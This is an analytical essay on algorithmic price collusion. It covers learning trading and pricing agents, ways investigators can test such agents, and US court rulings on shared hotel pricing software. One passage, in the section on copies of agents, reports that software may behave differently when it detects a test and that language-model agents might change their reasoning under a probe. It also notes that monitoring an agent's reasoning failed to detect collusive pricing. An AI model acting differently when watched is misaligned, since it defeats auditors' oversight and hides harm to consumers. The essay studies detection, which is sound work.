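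Dealers still partly followed the convention when they responded to the publicity. The SEC found that those who started using odd eighths in May 1994 generally first narrowed their own spreads to less than 75 cents, as the convention required. Open violations spread more slowly. In the Department's sample of 224 stocks, the share in which at least 1 percent of quotes broke the convention rose from 5 percent in December 1993 to 45 percent in March 1996. The average inside spread fell from 44 to 32 cents over the same period.

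The dealers settled without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from agreeing on spreads or the convention, and from harassing anyone who narrowed a spread. Each firm had to record and listen to 3.5 percent of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week. Each could still choose its own spread, and the order ruled out finding a violation "based solely on parallel conduct".

If trading agents kept the same spreads, the taping requirement would yield no evidence because the agents would make no calls. Investigators would have only the quote records, which are the part of the Nasdaq evidence that interdependent pricing can explain.

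### Two informed traders

Some trading agents profit from information instead of from a spread. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies these agents in a simulated market based on a standard model by Albert Kyle. In every period, a few informed traders learn what an asset will be worth at its end. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A third group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who placed them.

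A simple version shows what the informed traders gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is usually worth $100 and two traders learn that it will be worth $106 today. Each 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by $1. The table ignores noise traders, whose orders average zero.

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit today | 2,000 | $104 | $4,000 |
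| Both maximise their joint profit | 1,500 | $103 | $4,500 |

Smaller orders are more profitable when both traders place them, because they push the price up less. Each trader still has an incentive to defect. If one buys 2,250 shares while the other buys 1,500, the price is $103.75, and the larger buyer earns about $5,060 while the other earns $3,375. Restraint makes the price less accurate, since $103 is further from the true value than $104.

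Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents. Each agent chose how much to trade based on the asset's current value, its previous value and its previous price. It had no information about who else was trading or how its profits arose. Across a wide range of settings, the agents learned to trade less than they would under competition and earned supracompetitive profits. The market became less liquid, and prices reflected less of the traders' information.

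### Restraint that depends on the last price

The agents reached this result in two ways. When noise trading was light and many investors ignored the news, the agents learned something close to a price-trigger strategy. Economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described such strategies in 1984 for firms that can't see each other's output. Each trader keeps its orders small as long as the price stays within the range expected when everyone does the same. If the price leaves that range, each trades aggressively for a while and then returns to smaller orders.

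In the example, a price of $103 suggests that both traders bought 1,500 shares, and $103.75 suggests that one bought more. But noise traders who happened to buy 750 shares would produce the same price. The higher price is strong evidence that somebody defected if noise traders' net orders rarely exceed 100 shares. If they often trade thousands, the price is almost useless as evidence, and a threat based on it can't deter anyone.

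Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers can't sustain collusion when few investors ignore the news, however little noise trading there is. With few such investors, the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know. The price then reveals too little about their orders for anyone to police them.

Agents that don't know they have rivals can still learn the strategy. At first they all trade at random, and large orders look very profitable because the others often trade in small amounts or in the wrong direction. As random trading fades, every agent places large orders, and the estimated value of doing so falls. Through occasional experiments, the agents then learn that small orders earn more after periods in which the price moved only moderately. Once they all hold back in those periods, the price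 keeps moving moderately, which leads them to keep holding back. After a large price movement, trading aggressively still has the highest estimated value, so the agents do it, which looks like punishment to an observer.

### Restraint from a shared mistake

In noisier markets, or with few investors who ignore the news, price triggers failed, but the agents mostly still avoided trading aggressively. The cause was a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, in which agents discard aggressive strategies too early.

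Suppose noise traders buy 5,000 shares on the day the two traders learn the good news. The price rises by another $5. A trader that bought 2,000 shares expected to earn $4,000 but loses $6,000, while one that bought 1,500 expected to earn $4,500 but loses $3,000. The trader with the larger order sharply lowers its estimate for orders of that size and rarely tries one again, so it doesn't get the results that would correct for the bad luck.

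If the noise traders sell 5,000 shares instead, the larger order earns $14,000 and the agent's estimate of its profit becomes too high. The agent then keeps placing large orders until their average profit brings the estimate down, so only underestimates caused by bad luck persist. Noise affects large orders most, so the agents drift towards small ones, and each benefits from the others' error.

The routes can produce the same profits, but they respond differently when the market changes.

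| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more noise trading on excess profit | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of more patient agents | Rises | Little change |
| Effect of fewer informed traders | Rises | Rises |
| What follows a suspiciously large price movement | A spell of aggressive trading | No punishment |

The price-trigger agents are coordinating, because each holds back only while the price is consistent with the others holding back. Their behaviour has the same form as an understanding to hold back as long as others do. The over-pruning agents are not coordinating, because each would keep placing small orders even if a rival began placing large ones, at least until its own estimates changed. They resemble the sellers' agents that kept prices high because they had explored too little.

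A year of trading profits would not distinguish the two. The response to changes in noise might, but an investigator would need to observe the market in both calm and busy periods and know that nothing else had changed.

Dou and colleagues call both results collusion because they define it by profits and by whether an agent could gain by defecting at the others' expense. They accept that the second result might not count under the narrower definition Calvano and colleagues use. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word, asking how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues rule out agreement, communication and intent. Brown is right about the law, but Dou and colleagues use the word in the economists' sense. The objection is strongest against over-pruning, where the agents don't respond to each other.

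### An understanding with nobody in particular

The price-trigger agents never learn who the other traders are. If a tacit agreement needs a known partner, that alone would rule one out.

Ordinary commerce suggests that people can make an agreement without knowing who the other party is. People who trade on an exchange make binding contracts with strangers, as B2C2's program did on Quoine's exchange. The owner who advertises a reward for a lost dog doesn't know who will claim it, and Lewis's drivers share a convention with everyone else on the road. Nasdaq's traders also didn't need to know every dealer. The average stock had about eleven dealers and some had more than fifty, yet traders testified that they expected dealers at other firms to follow the convention. If the Department was right that they had an agreement, each dealer had it with whoever else made a market in the stock.

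The Nasdaq convention depended on traders knowing who had posted each quote, so that they could call the firm if they disliked it. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that showing dealers' identities made retaliation possible, and they found evidence that dealers used odd price steps more often when their quotes were anonymous. Without names, traders don't know whom to rebuke or excuse. A price-trigger agent can't tell whether anyone defected, and it may start trading aggressively because a pension fund bought that morning. A person who believed an understanding was in force would want to know whether someone had broken it or the price had moved for an unrelated reason.

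Anonymity also makes it harder for traders to give the outward sign of assent that the objective theory requires. In Dou and colleagues' market, each order becomes part of a total that includes the noise traders' orders, so no trader can show its own restraint.

The better view is that a tacit understanding can exist with an unnamed group, provided each member believes the others are holding back on the same terms and has some sign that they accept those terms. The Q-learning agents do not meet this condition, and would not meet it even if the screen showed traders' names, because, like the sellers' simple learners, they cannot represent what a rival thinks.

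A language-model agent could form the belief, for example by writing that the other informed traders all seem to be holding back. But as with sellers, prices alone would give it little reason to think the other traders had accepted anything.

### Bubbles and written reasons

Experiments with language-model traders have so far produced more evidence about mispricing than about agreement. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) put AI agents in experimental asset markets and scored the agents' written reasoning for twenty behavioural mechanisms. Changing the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular mechanisms significantly changed the size of market bubbles, so the instructions affected prices as well as the agents' explanations. Firms that gave their agents similar instructions might therefore push a price in the same direction without any of the agents responding to the others.

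Other agents may learn to create bubbles together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models informed traders who buy aggressively at the same time, draw in investors who chase rising prices, and then coordinate their selling. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, reported that learning agents can find such price paths when they plan ahead rather than simply react. An investigator who looked only for wide spreads and small orders would miss this coordinated buying and selling.

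### Rules that need no agreement

Section 1 applies to securities trading, but so do market-manipulation and antifraud rules, which can cover a trader who acts alone. A regulator using those rules may therefore not have to prove an agreement between rivals.

The SEC relied on rules of this kind after the Nasdaq investigation. Tapes from the investigation showed dealers asking each other to move their quotes so one of them could trade at a better price, often with a customer. The SEC's 1996 report said that such conduct might be unlawful manipulation or fraud, depending on the facts. It also said that parallel pricing was not necessarily a violation by itself, and that the convention had harmed investors whether or not it arose from explicit collusion. The SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran and policed Nasdaq, for failing to enforce its rules. SEC (1999)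 announced penalties of more than $26 million against 28 firms and suspensions for 51 people, for antifraud and other violations.

Some of the rules applied regardless of motive. Dealers had to honour the prices they posted, so a dealer who refused to trade at its own quote could break the rule even if no rival had asked it to refuse.

Manipulation rules are harder to apply to learning agents. Rule 10b-5, the main American antifraud rule, requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, which again raises the question of whose state of mind counts. Goldstein makes a similar point about detection methods based on communication or shared intent, since AI agents may reach the same outcome without either.

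The rules also fit some conduct much better than others. Inflating a price to sell to the investors who follow it is close to classic manipulation, but a trader that buys 1,500 shares when it could have bought 2,000 has posted no false quote and misled nobody, even if every other informed trader is doing the same.

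## Tests that probe an agent's strategy

A court can't rerun past events to see how a manager would have set prices if one rival had charged a different price. It can ask the manager, but the manager may lie or may not know. Harrington thinks this is why American law forbids communication that helps firms collude instead of forbidding the strategy itself. When software sets the price, the strategy is in principle observable.

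An investigator with access to a pricing agent can read its code to see whether a rival's price affects the agent's price. The investigator can also copy the agent, stop it from learning, and feed it a fictitious price cut to see how it responds. Without this access, an investigator can still use the agent's records to measure the profit a seller passed up (a regret audit), or use market prices to pick out markets that look unusual (a price screen).

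### Reading the code

To read an agent's code, an investigator needs the program and, if the agent learns, whatever it has learned. The investigator finds the step that produces the price, traces the data used in that step, and checks whether they include a rival's price and, if so, how it changes the agent's price.

Testing an agent's strategy can be quick when the agent follows a fixed rule. Sethi gives the example of a program that always charges 0.998 times its rival's price. An expert could see that it raises or cuts its price when the rival does. Sethi treats both this program and Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm that the Federal Trade Commission has challenged in court, as unambiguous cases of a collusive rule.

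The 0.998 rule, under which a seller charges 0.998 times its rival's price, can push prices down or up depending on the rival's rule. If both sellers use it and take turns updating, the price halves after about 350 updates. If the rival instead charges 1.01 times the seller's price, prices rise indefinitely, by about 0.8 percent with each pair of updates. An investigator therefore has to read both sellers' programs.

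Firms also have ordinary reasons to use rivals' prices, such as estimating their own demand. In a simple two-price market, Harrington would ban every rule that depends on a rival's past price, but he says he isn't proposing this for real markets. The test is whether the program sets its price to influence what the rival charges later. An instruction to drop to 22 for fourteen days after any rival goes below 26, and then return to 26, doesn't help forecast demand, so it would be much stronger evidence than the 0.998 rule.

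Code reveals less when the agent has learned its own rule. An expert can still read a Q-learning agent's table, but a large neural network stores its rule in a mass of numbers that nobody can interpret by inspection. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) adds that expert review is costly and could expose trade secrets.

Reading an agent's code is often most useful for clearing it of suspicion. If the mark-up programs have no access to each other's prices and don't learn, they can't be punishing each other's price cuts. A learning agent is harder to clear this way because, even without access to a rival's prices, it can still respond to a rival's cut when its own profits fall.

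### Forcing a price cut

For a forced-deviation test on sellers A and B, an investigator needs copies of both agents and a simulation of their customers. The steps are:

1. Switch off learning and let the copies run until their prices settle.
2. Make A's copy cut its price for one week, then let it choose its own prices again.
3. Run the copies again from the same starting point without the cut.
4. Compare B's prices and A's total profit in the two runs, then repeat the test with B making the cut.

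Suppose B's copy responds with two weeks of low prices, A's copy also prices low in those weeks, and both then return to the high price. Over the three weeks, A earns 15, 6 and 6 instead of 10, 10 and 10. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, these earnings are worth 25.3 instead of 27.1, so B's response makes the cut unprofitable. If B's copy doesn't respond, A gains 5 from the cut, and something else must explain why A had kept its price high.

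Calvano and colleagues used this method on their Q-learning agents, and Sethi proposes that enforcers do the same with an isolated copy of a suspect's software. Sethi compares it to an experiment with a game-playing program that had learned to reach a coin at the far end of each level. Researchers could not tell from the program's success which rule it was following. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the far end.

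Forcing a single price cut shows the response in only one situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, instead query frozen agents in every situation they could face and map where each situation leads. The table shows such a map for A and B, with A's price first.

| Last week's prices | Next if both always price low | Next under grim trigger | Next under a one-week punishment |
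|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Low, low | High, high | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low | Low, low | Low, low |
| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low | Low, low |
| Low, low | Low, low | Low, low | High, high |

Under the one-week punishment, any departure from the high price leads through "low, low" before prices recover. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for bottlenecks like this, which they can do without knowing costs, demand, or even which prices are high. Across 1,800 simulated pairs of Q-learning agents, the size of the bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit gain. Among the most patient pairs with a profit gain above 0.8, typically 223 of the 224 situations outside the settled prices led back to those prices through a single situation.

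The bottleneck measure does not detect a grim trigger, under which prices never recover after a cut. Three of the four situations then lead to permanently low prices, so the map looks competitive. In a three-price version of the market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained a grim trigger. Forcing a cut from the high price would reveal it.

A full map also quickly becomes too large. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a one-period memory can face 225 situations, while three such sellers who remember two periods can face more than 11 million.

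### When the copy misleads

A copy of a coordinating agent can look competitive when tested against a rival it did not train with. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired agents that had learned to coordinate with agents from other training runs, the average profit gain fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An investigator who has one firm's agent but only a stand-in for the other's could therefore clear both firms by mistake.

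Even without a copy of B's agent, the investigator can give A's frozen agent a record in which A priced high and B priced low, and see what it charges next. This shows A's immediate response to being undercut. It doesn't show whether that response would make undercutting unprofitable, because that also depends on what B does afterwards.

Harrington points out that an agent may have changed its rule since it set the prices that raised suspicion. Testing the earlier rule would require a dated copy of the agent from that period, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that an authority must also check that the copy is the version the firm used in the market. If the agent relies on a language model, the supplier may have since updated or withdrawn that model. The model's answers can also vary between runs, so the investigator would have to repeat each run many times and compare averages.

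Freezing an agent can also remove the behaviour under investigation, as it would with the coupled learners described earlier, so the test is worth running with learning both on and off.

Software may also behave differently when tested. Hartline and colleagues cite the emissions scandal at Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a test. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) raises a similar concern about language-model agents, which might adapt their reasoning once they detect a probe.

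Even an accurate test can make lawful price matching look like tacit agreement. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price keeps its price up while its rivals do and cuts it when they cut theirs. In the two-price market, this is tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price. Yet the shop may have made the promise only to attract customers who don't want to compare prices. Sethi accepts that watching a rival's prices to respond aggressively is the essence of competition.

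The depth and length of an agent's response to a price cut can help distinguish punishment from price matching. A price matcher goes no lower than its rival and raises its price again when the rival does, while a punishment may go lower or last longer than the rival's cut. A short, mild punishment will still look like matching. Two price matchers are also coordinating, whatever their owners intended, if each keeps its price up because the other would match a cut. The test measures how a response affects the rival's incentives, but it can't show why the firm chose that response.

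### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that needs no copy of the agent. It uses data the agent records while it is working. In their view, a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market, taking its rivals' prices as given. They measure the shortfall by swap regret, which they call calibrated regret:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

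Here pₜ is the price in period t, c is the cost of one unit, T is the number of periods, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p. The rule σ replaces some prices with others, for example "charge 8 whenever you charged 10". The auditor looks for the rule that would have added the most profit.

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 usually charges 10 and sells 10 units a week, for a profit of 80. At a price of 8, it would sell 16 units and make a profit of 96.

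The auditor can learn what would happen at 8 only if the seller sometimes charges it, so the agent must experiment and record the probability of each price. Suppose it charges 10 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05. Over 100 weeks it charges 8 five times and sells a total of 80 units in those weeks. Dividing 80 by 0.05, and then by 100 weeks, gives estimated sales of 16 units a week at 8. Replacing 10 with 8 would have added 16 to weekly profit in 95 percent of weeks, so the seller's regret is 15.2 a week. The auditor adds a margin of error, and the seller fails if the total is above a set limit.

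Comparing the seller's profit with what the best single price would earn is simpler but can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more, but charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would, and swap regret detects this. The audit also allows for innocent parallel pricing, such as business-district hotels all charging more on weekdays.

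A seller with a high price can still pass the test, because the auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost and accepts any cost within a plausible range. If the cost in the example were 5, the seller would earn 50 at a price of 10 and only 48 at a price of 8, so it would have no regret. A seller whose true cost is 2 therefore passes if the auditor considers 5 plausible.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found this problem with simulated Q-learning agents that had settled on high prices. The agents failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor's range of possible costs extended far above the true cost. Possible solutions are to investigate costs in each market or to require software vendors to record the cost each customer enters.

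Their paper also relaxes the original audit's condition that a seller give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every period. A shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail that condition. The refined version assumes that untried prices would have earned as much as they possibly could, and the seller passes if its regret is low even then. This adds little to the shop's regret, because it could not have sold more at 3.00 than at 2.99, so it missed at most a cent a unit. But a seller with a cost of 5 that charges only 10 and 8 might have sold as many as 16 units at 9 and earned 64, so it can't pass until it has tried that price.

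The refined audit evaluates what happened, not the program that produced it. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the toss selects the competitive one.

Both versions need a lot of data. Under the original formula, a seller that has only two prices and tries the rarer one 5 percent of the time needs about 7 million pricing decisions to reduce the margin of error to 5 percent of the top price with 95 percent confidence. At one decision a minute, that takes more than 13 years. The formula is a cautious upper bound, but the audit still suits busy online markets better than a shop that changes its prices weekly.

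The bigger difficulty for proving coordination is that the audit holds rivals' prices fixed. If A and B both follow the grim trigger, A earns 10 a week and would have earned 15 by undercutting B's actual price. Its regret is 5 a week, even though undercutting would have lost money once B responded. Human managers engaged in lawful conscious parallelism would fail the audit for the same reason. The two mark-up programs would also fail, because they forgo the same 5 a week, even though they don't respond to each other.

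Hartline and colleagues defend the standard as a rule for regulating software. They argue that firms lose little by having to use a low-regret algorithm because good ones already exist. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise treats low swap regret as a definition of competitive behaviour that one firm can meet whatever its rivals do. This is a reasonable case for a new rule, but under section 1 a failed audit shows only that a seller could have earned more at its rivals' actual prices. Sometimes only one seller fails, as in the market with high prices but no threats, where the learner would pass and the fixed seller would not.

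### Screening market prices

An outsider without access to either firm's software or records can still screen market prices. The outsider uses whatever is known about costs and demand to estimate how prices should move, then examines how actual prices differ from that estimate. The screen would flag prices that move together for no visible reason, stay unusually steady, or jump without a change in costs.

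Honest sellers can produce the same patterns, because they may share information that the analyst lacks. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that honest bidders' bids were strongly correlated in real auction data, so a screen needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. A high threshold also lets more coordinating sellers through.

Comparing markets can help. Sethi describes a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 29 percent if both did. A common rise in costs would not easily explain that difference. The result fits two programs that learned to coordinate, but it does not show how either would have responded to a particular price cut. (The price-adoption test for shared pricing software uses a similar comparison.)

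Screens are best used to decide where to investigate, because a record without a price cut can't show how either seller would respond to one.

### Prompts, logs and written reasons

A language-model agent's prompt is useful evidence about the firm because somebody there wrote or approved it. An instruction to match B's price and punish any cut for two weeks would show that A chose a reward-punishment strategy. An instruction to "keep to the price we settled with B" would point to an agreement. A prompt that asks only for long-run profit reveals little, since GPT-4 agents reached near-monopoly prices with prompts that didn't mention cooperation.

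Logs can settle questions about timing. If B's program cut its price at 9:00 and did not collect A's new price until 9:05, it was not responding to A's cut. Logs can also show when a person overrode the software, which version was running, and whether a manager had opened the results of a test. These details help with attribution because they connect what the agent did to what people at the firm knew.

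An agent's written reasoning is less reliable, and Lee and Park found that monitoring it is not enough to detect collusive pricing. But the reasoning can still suggest what to test. If an agent writes that it will respond to any discount with a week of low prices, an investigator can present it with a discount and check whether it does.

### What a positive result is worth

All of these tests make mistakes, so a positive result has to be weighed against how often the test gives one by accident. The likelihood ratio measures this:

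likelihood ratio = P(positive result if the agents coordinate) / P(positive result if they do not)

The odds of coordination after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Harrington uses the same ratio to judge a proposed list of banned algorithms, comparing how often the list would catch collusive programs with how often it would catch competitive ones.

Suppose 5 percent of agent pairs in an industry coordinate, and a test detects 90 percent of them. The table shows the results investigators would get from testing 1,000 pairs, 50 of which coordinate, at two false alarm rates.

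| | 20% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating pairs that test positive | 45 | 45 |
| Other pairs that test positive | 190 | 19 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 45 |
| Probability of coordination after a positive result | 19% | 70% |

With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, about four out of five positive results are wrong, because pairs that don't coordinate are so much more common. Catching every coordinating pair would raise the probability that a flagged pair is coordinating only from 19 to 21 percent. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2 percent instead would raise it to 70 percent.

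A second test can also reduce false alarms if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. Two independent positives, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, would raise the probability from 5 to about 52 percent. If lawful price matching causes false positives on both tests, the second positive adds almost no evidence.

These error rates are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones for commercial pricing software. Harrington suggests research that could begin to estimate them. Researchers would let learning agents compete in simulated markets, look for properties that appear with high prices but not with competitive ones, and ban those properties to see whether high prices become rarer. The estimates would still depend on how closely the simulations resembled real markets.

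If a result is equally likely whether or not the agents coordinate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of coordination don't change. The rule in *Matsushita* on conduct that fits lawful competition equally well rests on the same reasoning. The English rule from *The Aramis* is stricter than the arithmetic, because even an unlikely innocent explanation can defeat the claim.

### Certain coordination, uncertain agreement

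The table shows what perfect tests would find for each of the three histories that could have produced a year of matching high prices.

| Test | Managers agreed by phone | Agents learned to punish cuts | Mark-up programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or learned table | Price depends on the rival's | Price depends on the rival's | No link to the rival's price |
| Forced price cut | The other agent cuts too | The other agent cuts too | No response |
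| Regret audit with known costs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Price screen | Steady high prices | Steady high prices | Steady high prices |

Only the code and the forced price cut distinguish the mark-up programs from the others. Every likelihood ratio between the phone call and the learned rule is 1, so none of the evidence helps tell those two apart.

Proof of coordination makes an agreement more likely, because it rules out firms whose agents ignore each other. How much more likely depends on how often agents learn to coordinate by themselves. For example, one pair of firms in 100 might have agreed on prices, with all such pairs using agents that coordinate. If 85 percent of the other pairs learn to coordinate without an agreement, only about 1 percent of coordinating pairs have agreed. If 1 percent of the others learn to, about half have agreed. Once a pair is known to coordinate, forcing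 more price cuts can't change either figure.

Unlike managers, software agents can be retrained from scratch. An investigator could retrain many copies, with no contact between the firms, and count how many pairs end up with the same strategy. If most pairs do, the strategy is weak evidence of an agreement. If almost none do, somebody may have built it into the agents, although one firm could have done so without the other's knowledge. A plaintiff would still need evidence of what passed between the firms to show that both were involved.

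Sethi would close this gap by having the law treat a firm's use of a collusive algorithm as the extra fact that turns tacit collusion into tacit agreement. Harrington would instead use the tests to enforce his proposed ban on certain pricing algorithms, probably under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement.

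## What courts infer from the use of shared pricing software

Shared pricing software is one vendor's product that recommends or sets prices for several competitors. It gives a plaintiff more evidence to use than two separately built agents do, because every competitor has dealt with the vendor and may have sent it confidential data. The real decisions closest to the case of sellers A and B involve this kind of software.

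### A wheel without a rim

Lawyers compare competitors' use of the same pricing software to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, its contract with each competitor is a spoke, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chains were the hub, and their letter naming all eight distributors helped to prove that the distributors had agreed with one another.

Nobody disputes that a firm has an agreement with the vendor whose software it licenses. A court asks whether that agreement harms competition and weighs any harm against the benefits, unless there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Competitors with a rim have fixed prices, which is illegal "per se", so the court doesn't weigh harms against benefits. Most cases about shared software therefore depend on whether the plaintiff can show a rim.

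### Las Vegas

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, the company whose software recommended their room prices. Each hotel continuously sent Cendyn's main program its own prices and occupancy, and received new recommendations at least daily. Another Cendyn tool collected competitors' public prices. The hotels had signed up one by one over about ten years. Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90 percent of the recommendations.

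The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. The trial court found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences had together raised prices. The appeal judges therefore had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with one another.

On that assumption, the judges found that the licences left the hotels as free to compete as before. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same researcher that guests like to sleep late, each may start to charge for a later check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The judges added that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient.

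The comparison works because the research is about customers. It would fail if the researcher also told each hotel its competitors' private prices. The judges said in a footnote that their analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels, but the guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control over its prices. A pricing agent is closer to that arrangement than to Cendyn's optional recommendations. But making recommendations optional doesn't protect competitors who agree to follow them. In an earlier case, the same court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a nonbinding price list because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point.

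### Atlantic City

In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the plaintiffs were guests of Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same vendor's software. Unlike the Las Vegas guests, they kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They also alleged that the software processed each hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy "along with" the same kinds of data from its competitors.

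According to the guests, the recommended rates went automatically into each hotel's booking system. Staff needed permission to override them and were supposed to do so only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff overrode them. A Cendyn executive publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Cendyn also allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they could charge much higher prices than they could independently.

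Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years, they could still set their own prices, and the judge saw no allegation that Cendyn pooled their data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026.

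It first identified the hotels' parallel conduct as their continuing use of the software and the simultaneous rise in their rates. On this view, it matters little that the hotels started using the software on different dates, because software that adapts to new data could begin to coordinate prices once the last hotel had joined.

The court then considered plus factors. The hotels had a motive, because they had struggled financially since the 2008 recession. They also seemed to be acting against their own interests. A casino hotel loses more from an empty room than an ordinary hotel does, because the missing guest would also have gambled. Falling occupancy should therefore have led at least some of the hotels to cut their rates. The court thought they would keep rates high only if they knew their competitors would too. It could "think of no other explanation", and it thought this supported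 an inference of collusion.

Another possible explanation is interdependent pricing, in which a hotel keeps its rates up because it expects competitors to match any cut. In *Valspar*, the same court accepted that explanation for 31 parallel price announcements. The hotels' business may also have changed. By the court's figures, the casinos' share of industry revenue fell from about 72 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019, while the rooms' share rose from 11 to 19 percent. The alleged scheme could have caused part of that shift, but if gambling had become less important for other reasons, the hotels had less reason to fill rooms cheaply. The Hard Rock, a defendant that opened in 2018, also doesn't fit the pattern, because its rates show no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

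The court's reasoning about what the hotels knew is more persuasive. The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on everyone's confidential data, and knew that the others knew this too. This is close to the common knowledge that Lewis requires for a convention. The hotels also supplied the data, which a seller pricing interdependently has no need to do. A hotel has good reason to watch its competitors' public rates, but much less reason to let them benefit from its private ones.

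The Third Circuit wrote that there is rarely a legitimate business reason for contributing data in such circumstances. That may be too strong, because a hotel might contribute its data in return for better forecasts of demand. The court itself cites research finding that better forecasts can make it more tempting to undercut competitors when customers are willing to pay high prices.

The court also relied on the 90 percent acceptance rate as a sign that the hotels had committed themselves to a common plan. In a brief supporting the hotels, the International Center for Law & Economics drew the opposite conclusion from the recommendations the hotels overrode. The court answered that firms can fix prices without always keeping to them. That is correct, but the 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from Cendyn's own statements about its customers in general. According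 to the brief, thousands of hotels in many places use the software. If hotels with no competitor on the system also accept 90 percent of recommendations, then that rate is normal for Cendyn's customers and is little evidence of an agreement. Cendyn's records could show whether the Atlantic City hotels accepted more than others did.

Near the end of its opinion, the court quotes a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell each of them what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The test helps separate the conduct from the technology, but it doesn't show that there is a rim, meaning an agreement among the firms themselves. If each firm thought it was Bob's only client, Bob would be coordinating the market without any such agreement.

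### How far the two decisions conflict

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Pooling of confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90 percent, from Cendyn's advertising | 90 percent, from Cendyn's statements |
| Overriding a recommendation | Needed permission | Needed permission, was for extreme circumstances, and affected the hotel's score |
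| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Lawyers disagree about whether the decisions conflict. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) argues that the courts reached opposite results on very similar facts, though it also lists the differences. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the decisions largely reconcilable.

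The second view is right about what the courts decided. The Ninth Circuit wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a vendor's recommendations, but it did not consider whether the Las Vegas hotels had done so. The Third Circuit did not suggest that separate licences are enough to break the law without such an agreement. The second view conflicts instead with the rulings of the trial courts in Nevada and New Jersey, which each looked for a rim in similar allegations and found none.

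The appeal courts interpret the same behaviour differently. The Las Vegas guests complained that the software had led hotels to stop trying to fill every room and to charge more instead. The Ninth Circuit replied that firms are expected to maximise profit. In the Atlantic City case, a similar change counted as evidence of collusion.

The most important difference, the pooling of data, also depends on how a judge reads a complaint. The New Jersey trial judge and the Third Circuit read the same allegations in opposite ways (Holland & Knight, 2026).

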